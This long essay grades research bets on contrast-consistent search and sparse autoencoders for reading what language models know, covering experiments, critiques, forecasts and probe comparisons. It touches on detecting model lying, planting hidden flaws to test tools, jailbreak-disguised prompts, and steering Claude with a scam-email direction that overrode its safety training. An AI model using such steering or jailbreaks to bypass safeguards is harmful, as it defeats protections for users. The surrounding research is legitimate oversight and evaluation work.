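In March 2023, Roger published experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He first measured the accuracy of random, untrained probes, choosing their sign as Burns and colleagues had. On some easy datasets the probes averaged 75%, far above the 52% that coin tosses would give, which suggests that many directions carry some information about the right answer on these datasets.

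CCS still did better than random probes. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy means making a fifth as many errors, and that he doubted random probes would do that well on most models and datasets. He recalled trying them once in a narrow setting and getting close to chance.

Roger then tested whether CCS had found a unique direction by running it repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. Burns replied that he had never claimed the direction was unique, and that the 20 probes might classify statements in nearly the same way. If so, finding many of them would matter less. But Roger's result made Burns's plan to list a few candidates and choose between them look harder.

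Some of the probes also didn't behave much like measures of truth. On new questions their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4 (0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2). They often rated both versions of a question true, or both false, but gave the right answer because the error on one side was smaller. On GPT-J, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of the text could sharply reduce accuracy when CCS used the model's last layer, as the original paper did, but using an earlier layer helped.

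Later that year, according to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone could never guarantee finding truth. The LessWrong reviewer thought some of their results suggested that normalisation hadn't fully removed the final "yes" or "no", which was one of Huben's worries.

Farquhar and colleagues gave the most general criticism in December 2023. They proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even an irrelevant one such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd, and suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the confidence term is 0 because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe therefore has the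 lowest possible loss, although it answers "yes" whenever the number of letters is even.

The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe on a real model's activations could represent it or that training would find it. In an experiment with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, the team added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. CCS and the clustering methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to chance. The clustering methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points.

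Normalisation was meant to remove such irrelevant features, but it removes only the direction that separates "yes" from "no". It leaves any direction that represents a combination, such as "banana with yes, or shed with no", which a probe can use to detect the added word. Few people would have predicted this in 2022. When the team explained it in an online discussion, another researcher said it would be shocking if models stored such combinations in general, and the team agreed that this was speculation.

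The team also tried more natural distractions than "Banana", which nobody would add to a real dataset. In one experiment, each prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the methods learned to predict Alice's opinion, though they may have been detecting something simpler, such as whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In another, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced Alice's wrong answers for those texts, while the clustering methods mostly stayed accurate. On a set of questions designed to get models to repeat misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate.

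Some of these problems were visible in the paper from the start, while others took a year to find:

| Problem | What it took to find it | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Simple clustering does nearly as well | Reading the paper's own results | December 2022 |
| The choice of sign used the test answers | Reading one sentence of the paper | December 2022 |
| Untrained probes do well on easy datasets | A small experiment | March 2023 |
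| Many directions do about equally well | Several runs of CCS with added constraints | March 2023 |
| Irrelevant properties can have a perfect loss | A few lines of algebra | December 2023 |
| CCS picks up random words and other people's opinions | New experiments | December 2023 |

The comparison with untrained probes comes closest to being an easy check that Burns and colleagues should have run and published. It would have made their result look less striking, but CCS still did better than the untrained probes, so it wouldn't have been a reason to abandon the project. They did run and publish the clustering comparison, although it weakened the case for their own loss function.

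It is harder to judge whether someone should have found the algebraic proof earlier. Many people studied CCS closely in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues present their proof as new even after reviewing several earlier critiques. The algebra looks obvious once written down, and anyone could have done it with the formula in the CCS paper, but if specialists didn't find the proof in a year of close study, missing it in early 2023 isn't evidence of carelessness.

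### Whether readers overrated the results

Roger called the research direction promising but thought that people "often got a bit carried away" with their conclusions from the experiments. When the Google DeepMind team published its criticism, a LessWrong moderator wrote that people had frequently described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment work, and that dozens had wanted to start research on it. Others later suggested that CCS drew enthusiasm because the problem of latent knowledge was new, work on the internals of models was popular, and CCS expressed truth as a simple formula.

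Burns's post lists claims that the paper did not show to be true, including that existing models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that CCS could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, and that CCS could detect deliberate lying. People who read that list and still thought CCS could detect lies were responsible for their own mistake.

Burns and his co-authors deserve some of the blame too. The paper was less careful than the post, and far more researchers outside the alignment community would have read it. Its abstract calls the method "purely unsupervised", while the main text mentions in a single sentence that test answers were used to choose the sign. The paper also included a chart of the probe's predictions without saying that they came from the training data, which made the probe look more consistent than it was on new questions. Burns acknowledged this when Roger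 pointed it out, and said the team would correct it. The LessWrong reviewer called the results "somewhat overstated" but credited the paper with a significant contribution.

Neither criticism changes the grade for starting the project, because both concern what people wrote or believed after the results were in. But overrating the results could have led to worse decisions in 2023. Someone who committed a year to CCS after reading only the abstract may have acted sensibly on what they knew, but they could have learned by spending an hour on the rest of the paper that simple clustering did almost as well. Evidence that is free and easy to find counts as available, even if the person making the decision didn't look at it.

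### The decision to continue after December 2023

When it published, the Google DeepMind team also polled five of its members. They put the chance that CCS would not directly help anyone implement an alignment strategy at over 95%, and the chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not at about 70%. These forecasts are useful for grading because they are dated and specific, but the forecasters had just spent a long time on a method that disappointed them.

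If a failure teaches nothing, a project with a 5% chance of success has to be worth at least 20 times its cost when it succeeds. At 30%, it has to be worth only a little over three times its cost. However, 30% was the chance that *some* method of this kind would help, and any single project would have had a lower chance.

Where people can label at least some examples, a probe trained with labels is a simpler alternative to contrast-consistent search, and the Google DeepMind team thought this was probably feasible in many ordinary cases. It would not solve the original problem of questions too hard for people to label, unless a probe trained on easy questions also worked on hard ones.

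Continuing with CCS unchanged was therefore a poor bet by 2024, except as an easy-to-run baseline. Trying to repair it was more reasonable. For example, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a modest project aimed at a known fault in CCS, which implicitly assumes that truth is the most prominent difference between the two versions in a contrast pair, apart from the final "yes" or "no". The repair sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a distracting feature has less effect.

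Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to keep looking for other unsupervised methods. Someone who accepted the 30% figure and thought that supervision would eventually fail had a good case for continuing. Others had good reason to work on something else, because they expected that models would always contain convincing imitations of other people's beliefs and that adding more consistency rules wouldn't distinguish these from the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues leaned towards this view, though their search for cases of CCS finding the beliefs of political groups produced only messy results.

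### Later unsupervised methods

The most successful later method is internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Burns and Roger are both co-authors. ICM doesn't look for a direction in a model's activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model itself finds predictable, in the sense that it could guess each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

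*U* = *α* Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − *I*,

where *yᵢ* is the label for example *xᵢ*, *I* counts logical contradictions between labels, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time. It fixes contradictions as it goes and usually keeps a change only if the score improves. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

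ICM did much better than CCS, scoring 77.0% against 67.0% on checking solutions to maths problems, 90.9% against 63.0% on spotting common misconceptions, and 68.0% against 53.0% on judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. The two methods aren't fully comparable, since ICM fine-tunes the model and CCS trains only a small probe. On the maths and misconception tasks, ICM also came within about a percentage point of training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. By their measure, the assistant was about as good overall as one trained on human labels, though it was worse at maths and coding.

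These results vindicate Burns's broader hope that useful training signals can come from a model without human labels. They support CCS less, because Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to requiring labels to predict each other. Checking for contradictions mainly stops the search from settling on a useless answer, such as giving every example the same label.

ICM also works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. In one test, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for this kind of limit, which is that such methods succeed when the original model already closely approximates whatever produced the data. That condition is hard to verify for questions that no human can answer.

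In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, again including Roger, tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods under harder conditions. They didn't run ICM, but they included a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. Most of the methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even though the prompt asked whether the statements were true. Many did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions, the methods were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths. The method similar to ICM marked every liberal opinion as correct.

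No method worked reliably under all three conditions, and combining methods helped only sometimes. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, warns that such failures could go unnoticed until they had done serious harm, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

As of December 2026, whether the bet succeeded depends on what counts as the bet. CCS itself has not become a reliable way to find out what a model knows. The wider search for unsupervised methods has produced something useful on ordinary tasks, but it hasn't yet solved the problem that Burns and colleagues set out to solve. ICM's success is some evidence that people who kept looking after December 2023 had judged the odds well. It is only weak evidence about the 2022 decision, because ICM relies mainly on a different idea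 and appeared two and a half years later, when researchers had much stronger models.

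## Sparse autoencoders: the decision to start in 2022 and 2023

In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of tiny networks that might explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. Over the next year, three groups made the first bets on sparse autoencoders (SAEs): a team at the AI safety company Conjecture, a group of researchers from several small organisations, and Anthropic. In September and October 2023, two teams published the first substantial results from SAEs on language models. These results came after the three groups had decided to try the method, so they can't count in favour of those decisions.

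### Superposition

Many researchers had hoped to understand a network one neuron at a time, with each neuron standing for one concept. Some neurons do stand for one concept, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

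Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave a possible reason in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a network stores more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The idea was older, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier clear demonstration of it.

Their toy network compresses a list of feature strengths *x* into a smaller number of units, *h* = *Wx*, then tries to recover the list as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are three features but only two units, *b* is zero, and the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the network gets back 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the −0.5s into zeros, so the network recovers the list exactly. If the first two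 features are active together, each comes back as 0.5 instead of 1. The overlap therefore causes errors only when features are active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is active together in one case in 10,000 on average. But each unit helps store more than one feature, so neither unit has a single meaning.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with five features and two units. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important, but when they were rare, it stored more. Researchers at Redwood Research and DeepMind reproduced some of the results, and in October 2022 *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* analysed a similar toy model. Superposition was now a credible explanation for neurons with several meanings. But the networks were tiny and the data artificial, and Elhage and colleagues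 wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### The remedies people considered

Researchers aimed to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues hoped the list would help people rule out certain harmful behaviours and notice problems that nobody had thought to look for. Linear probes can't produce such a list because they need labelled examples.

"Toy Models of Superposition" named three approaches, one of which was to train models that don't use superposition. In the toy networks this took only a small penalty on activity, but the paper predicted that it would make real language models much worse. Anthropic tried it anyway and ran into a different problem, which Bricken and colleagues explain with an example. A model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next word.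 If the neuron is on only for A, the model is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. This is a good argument against the first approach, but Anthropic found it after September 2022, so it can't help justify a choice made that autumn.

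The second approach was to take an ordinary model and work out its feature directions afterwards. Mathematicians and neuroscientists had studied this problem since the 1990s under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. Arora and colleagues had suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a sum of vectors for its separate senses. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to all the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The main worry was scale, because the data for a large model might be a table of millions of neurons by billions of words, and the dictionary might need to be a thousand times larger than the set of neurons.

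The third approach combined the other two by training models with less superposition and then decoding the superposition that remained. Others looked for a different unit of analysis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), for example, divides a network's activation space into regions.

Reconstructing these options from the Anthropic paper requires care because its online version, still dated September 2022, now cites Conjecture's success with SAEs on toy data, which came three months later.

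### The method and its first test

An SAE is one of the simplest forms of dictionary learning. Let *â* stand for the weighted sum of directions with which it rebuilds an activation list *a*. It computes the strengths *f* in that sum as

*f* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*)

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the directions to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *α*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second charges for every active direction, and *α* sets the price. If *α* is too low, too many directions are active at once, and if it is too high, too few are. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the charge by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. (Bricken and colleagues also subtract a learned constant from *a* and add it back at the end.)

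The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength. If the correct strength is 2 and *α* is 1, the loss is (2 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1.5. A reader of Conjecture's work gave this example after the 2023 papers had come out. Anyone could have derived the problem from the formula in 2022, but it is fixable and does not justify avoiding the method.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran the first test for Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published in December 2022. They made artificial activations from a known set of directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained SAEs on these activations. To their slight surprise, the SAEs recovered almost all of the true directions, even with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

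The team then tried a small language model with six layers, and the results were much less clear. SAEs that find the true features should agree with each other, but SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different ones. The team also estimated, very tentatively, that a model with activation lists of only 256 numbers had more than 100,000 features. If that was right, training SAEs for the largest models might cost more than training the models. In their report, they openly discussed whether to continue and said that building models without superposition was looking increasingly attractive.

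The toy result was only weak evidence that SAEs would work on real models. The team had built the data as sparse sums of fixed directions, so the test showed that SAEs could find such directions if they existed, but not that real models have them. Suppose someone gave SAEs a 20% chance of working on real models, and thought they had a 95% chance of passing the toy test if they were going to work and a 70% chance if they weren't. A pass would raise the 20% only to about 25%. The poor results on the language model would then lower it, though undertraining could plausibly explain them, and Sharkey later came to think it did.

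The team did further work in January and February 2023 and reported it in *Minor sparse coding update*. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted that June, reproduced the toy result and described the update as promising, at least for extremely small models. It also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. So someone joining in the summer of 2023 had a method that several people had reproduced on artificial data, but nobody had yet shown that it worked well on a language model of useful size.

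### The first results on language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To measure how interpretable a direction was, they showed GPT-4 text that activated it and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the direction would respond to other text. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations.

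SAE directions scored far higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods in the early layers. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The absolute scores were often modest. Of the first five directions listed for one layer, the best scored 0.57 and the worst −0.11. When the team replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. They also varied *α* and found no point where the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity changed sharply, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

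Bricken and colleagues studied an even simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation lists. Their main SAE had 4,096 directions. One of these responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the direction was active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script this selectively. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar direction.

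One author rated a sample of neurons and SAE directions without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median SAE direction scored 12, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used an explanation of each neuron or direction to predict which words it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE directions and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The main SAE preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and the largest, with 131,072 directions, preserved 94.5%.

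These are good results for a first attempt. The teams had set out to find something easier to interpret than neurons, and two independent measures showed that SAE directions were. But neither team tested SAEs against the best existing method on a task that people wanted done for its own sake. Bricken and colleagues also wrote that they had looked for a simple metric for whether an SAE was working and hadn't found one they trusted.

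### The objections in print before 2024

The oldest objection came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021), which looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in the language model BERT. For one neuron, these sentences were about the meanings of songs when drawn from Quora questions and about historical events when drawn from Wikipedia. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

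Two people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated each neuron or random direction. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of sets of sentences drawn at random. A readable set of top examples is therefore almost no evidence that a direction means something to the model, because a meaningless direction is about as likely to have one. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but the warning applied directly to SAEs, which also produce directions for people to interpret.

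Both 2023 teams took some account of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues included random directions in their comparison, and Bricken and colleagues rated examples from across the full range of activity, not only the strongest. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also recommended testing each interpretation on several collections of text, but Cunningham and colleagues wrote and tested their explanations on the same collection, so they only partly answered the objection.

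In early 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, made a more practical complaint in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He asked why interpretability tools weren't already more useful on real problems if they were supposed to help make AI safe. On the podcast AXRP that May, he discussed testing the tools by deliberately putting a Trojan, a hidden flaw, into a network and seeing whether they could find it. Supporters of SAEs had themselves pointed out that nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against them. Planting a flaw avoids this problem because the researcher knows what the tools should find.

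In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He also doubted that it could detect deception, and thought it might speed up dangerous progress in AI. He said he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion. Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Ngo's point is a fair defence of exploratory research in general, but because it applies to all such research, it can't show that SAEs were a better bet than some other exploratory project.

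Several of these warnings resemble problems that researchers later found:

| Later problem | Closest warning before 2024 |
|---|---|
| A simpler method did better on a practical task | Segerie, August 2023, about interpretability in general |
| SAEs score about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones | Bolukbasi and colleagues, April 2021, about neurons and random directions |
| SAEs of different sizes find different features | Conjecture, December 2022, and both of the 2023 SAE papers |
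| Rebuilding activations loses information the model uses | Both of the 2023 SAE papers |
| A direction stays inactive although its concept is present | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023, in a mild form |

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported the second problem, which is that SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers. Bricken and colleagues had checked for this in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights and training an SAE on the result. Many of the directions responded to single words, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others, so they concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. The check was sensible, but it relied on their own reading of the directions and not on those scores.

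Nanda illustrates the last problem with a "starts with E" direction that stays inactive on "elephant". Bricken and colleagues noticed that their Arabic direction missed a common prefix, and that another Arabic direction was active there instead. They treated such gaps as broad features splitting into narrower ones, and thought this splitting might even be useful. Few readers in 2023 could have known that the gaps would become a serious difficulty.

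Conjecture's warning about cost has held up less well. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure of 100,000 features because many people had read too much into it, and Google DeepMind did not give cost as its reason for changing course in 2025. Yet a reader in early 2023 would have had good reason to take this warning more seriously than most of the others, since it was specifically about SAEs and came from people who had just trained some.

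### Grading the decision to start

Of these objections, only the one from Bolukbasi and colleagues had been published when Conjecture and Anthropic took up the problem in the autumn of 2022. It was a reason to test SAEs carefully rather than avoid them. Casper's was available to anyone starting in mid-2023, and Segerie's only to people who joined near the end of the period.

The first tests also took few resources. Conjecture's report had three authors and came out about three months after the Anthropic paper that prompted it, so it took at most about nine person-months of work. For Cunningham and colleagues, a typical training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, and their funding included modest sources such as a research grant and a training programme for new researchers. Anthropic made a larger bet. *Towards Monosemanticity* has 24 authors, five of them core contributors,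 and the team trained 90 dictionaries for it.

Suppose a project of this larger kind took five researcher-years. The table gives invented but plausible estimates from a sceptic and a supporter for the four possible results listed earlier.

| Result | Worth in researcher-years | Sceptic's chance | Supporter's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and precise list of features | 200 | 1% | 10% |
| Rough but useful tool | 15 | 15% | 35% |
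| Failure that changes what others do | 2 | 45% | 35% |
| Nothing of use | 0 | 39% | 20% |
| Average value after costs | | 0.2 | 21 |

The sceptic expects roughly to break even. A harsher sceptic, who moved the 1% chance of a complete list to "nothing of use", would expect to lose about two researcher-years, but would still have had little reason to oppose a first test on the scale of Conjecture's. The complete list accounts for most of the supporter's expected value, contributing 20 of the 26 researcher-years before subtracting the work invested. The hope of a complete list was therefore needed to justify heavy investment, but not to justify starting.

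The alternatives don't change this judgment much. Linear probes took less compute and were better understood, but they couldn't produce a full list of features. Training models without superposition was a serious alternative in 2022, and Anthropic explored it alongside dictionary learning, so it didn't rely on one approach. Testing existing tools on planted flaws would have been a good use of the same people's time, but it would have complemented work on SAEs, since someone has to build a tool before anyone can test it.

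Starting work on SAEs in 2022 or early 2023 was a good decision. The method followed from a plausible account of why neurons are hard to interpret, it had precedents, and a few months of work could show whether it was worth pursuing. Several groups took it up, but this is only weak evidence that the decision was good, because the groups influenced each other. All of them were responding to the same Anthropic paper, and Sharkey supervised the project by Cunningham and colleagues.

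A reasonable sceptic in October 2023 would have agreed that the first tests were worth running and that SAE directions were easier to read than neurons. But the sceptic would have said that readable directions were not necessarily useful, and would have asked for a trial against a simple baseline, or on a planted flaw, before anyone put much more into SAEs. A reasonable supporter would have answered that the models were tiny, the method was a year old, and larger SAEs were already capturing more of what the model did, but would have had no good argument against running the trial as well.

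## Sparse autoencoders: the decision to scale up and continue

By the end of 2023, two teams had shown that sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions in small models were easier to interpret than neurons. Spending far more on the method was a new decision, and the people who made it had evidence nobody had in 2022. But they didn't know whether SAEs would work on the models people used, or whether a working SAE could do anything useful that a simpler method couldn't.

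### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind built

Anthropic's interpretability team made scaling a major priority and published its results in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They called a direction dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

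| Directions in the SAE | Share that were dead | Directions in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Many of the directions were easy to name. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. The directions also affected the model's behavior. When the team held a scam-email direction well above its normal strength, Claude wrote a scam email that its safety training would usually have prevented.

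Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". Their only comparison with a simpler method covered a few concepts. For each one, they built a probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find the SAE direction. They couldn't interpret the probes and mostly couldn't steer the model with them. This result favours SAEs, but people normally train probes on far more examples. The team said it remained to be seen whether the advantage would matter in practice.

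The paper also gave a reason to doubt the most ambitious hope for SAEs, a complete list of the model's features. The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding them all, and that doing so with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. In the estimates given earlier for the decision to start, a complete list accounted for most of the supporter's expected value. Anyone who put more money into SAEs after May 2024 therefore needed a plan for training them with much less computing power, or a reason to value an incomplete list.

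Google DeepMind's large project aimed to give a complete set of SAEs to researchers outside large companies, most of whom could not afford to train their own. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million directions in total, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and parts of a third. The open problems they listed included how to measure an SAE's quality and how to apply SAEs productively to real tasks.

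By then, researchers had made a few small comparisons between SAEs and other methods. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda used SAEs to steer GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A single SAE direction for anger worked better than an existing steering method, but the results for weddings were mixed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed judging SAEs on specific tasks by comparing them with feature dictionaries that researchers build with knowledge of the right concepts. Makelov (2024) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* that one type of SAE did almost as well as the hand-built features on one such task, working out which person a sentence refers to. These results were encouraging, but nobody needed an AI system to do any of these tasks.

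### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper wanted evidence that interpretability tools work on real problems. On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic's paper came out, he published ten predictions about what it would contain. The table shortens his wording and reasons, which are given on the Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

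| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the inputs that activate a direction look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour using hand-picked directions | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model through the SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that the SAE blocks harmful abilities that were absent from its training data | 20% | No |
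| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new flaw that wasn't in the training data | 5% | No |
| Use the SAE to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE directions | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, with no hand-picking | 5% | No |

Interpretability researchers had already done things like the top three. Casper thought the other seven could show that SAEs were practically useful, provided the SAEs did better than competing methods.

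On the day the paper came out, Casper scored it in *EIS XIII* (2024). For each prediction with probability *p*, the paper got 1 − *p* if it did the thing and −*p* if it didn't. The total is the number of things the paper did minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper praised the paper's experiments but concluded that it fell short of his expectations. He said he was beginning to worry that "safety washing", or research done to look responsible, might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

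A score of −0.74 is too close to zero to support a strong conclusion. If the ten items are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.04, so the standard deviation is about 1.02. The paper's score is less than three-quarters of a standard deviation below zero. Under Casper's probabilities, a paper would do three or fewer of the ten things about 43% of the time, and none of the bottom seven about 33% of the time. The items probably aren't independent, because a team interested in practical tests would be likely to run several. That would widen the spread and make the shortfall even less surprising. A critic could still fault the team for leaving out practical comparisons, but would have to argue that they mattered and were feasible, which the score doesn't show.

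A common way to score a forecaster is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Casper's squared errors on the ten predictions add up to 0.2226, so his Brier score is about 0.022. Someone who had guessed that three of the ten events would happen, but not which, could have said 30% for each and scored 0.21.

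If Casper's probabilities were exactly right, his expected Brier score was about 0.10. He did better than that because every event he thought likely happened and none of the others did, which had a 25% chance by his own estimates. He may have been a little too cautious, or lucky, but ten predictions are too few to tell.

The Brier score is evidence that Casper knew what sort of paper Anthropic's team would write. It is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs were a good bet, since an experiment can be missing from a paper because the team never tried it. Casper doubted that Anthropic was working on one of the seven. He didn't think SAE research was misguided. One reader replied to him that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments but not the scaling experiment.

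Another reader's comment on the same post was closer to a forecast about SAEs themselves. The reader found text that was clearly about AI risk but barely activated the direction Anthropic had labelled as AI risk. The reader had picked the example by hand, but worried that SAE directions might miss many cases of dangerous behaviour and so be unreliable for detecting it.

The market was on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's ten items within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the remaining seven. At one point, traders on Manifold gave it a 16% chance. It resolved "no" on 2 June 2025, after its creator presumed that the answer was no and gave others time to disagree. It would also have resolved "no" if researchers had achieved four of the seven, so the result is consistent with a few practical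 successes, though not with five or more.

### Tests against simpler methods

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that classifiers built on SAE directions did slightly better than baselines at detecting biology-related misuse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues then tested SAE probes much more widely, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline had been on the front page. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope.

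For each task, the team chose whichever of five standard methods did best on a validation set and scored it on fresh data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. If SAEs were useful, adding them should have raised the average score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation for 14 tasks, but the average score on fresh data fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or one answer was rare. Under those conditions, SAE probes did best on validation for up to 40 tasks, but the average score still didn't improve.

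SAE probes also did worse than the baseline on several tasks when the test data differed from the training data. One direction, for example, recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64.

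The team also found a plausible reason for Anthropic's more favourable result. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text, as Anthropic's had, while the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the team added a baseline that could also use the whole text. Anthropic had let its baseline use the whole text too, but in a way that Kantamneni and colleagues found worked poorly.

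Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their own test of whether probes could spot users with harmful intentions. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They then tested them on prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks, and on harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for a harmful text to be repeated in capitals. They expected the SAE probes to do better on these new prompts, because a probe that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

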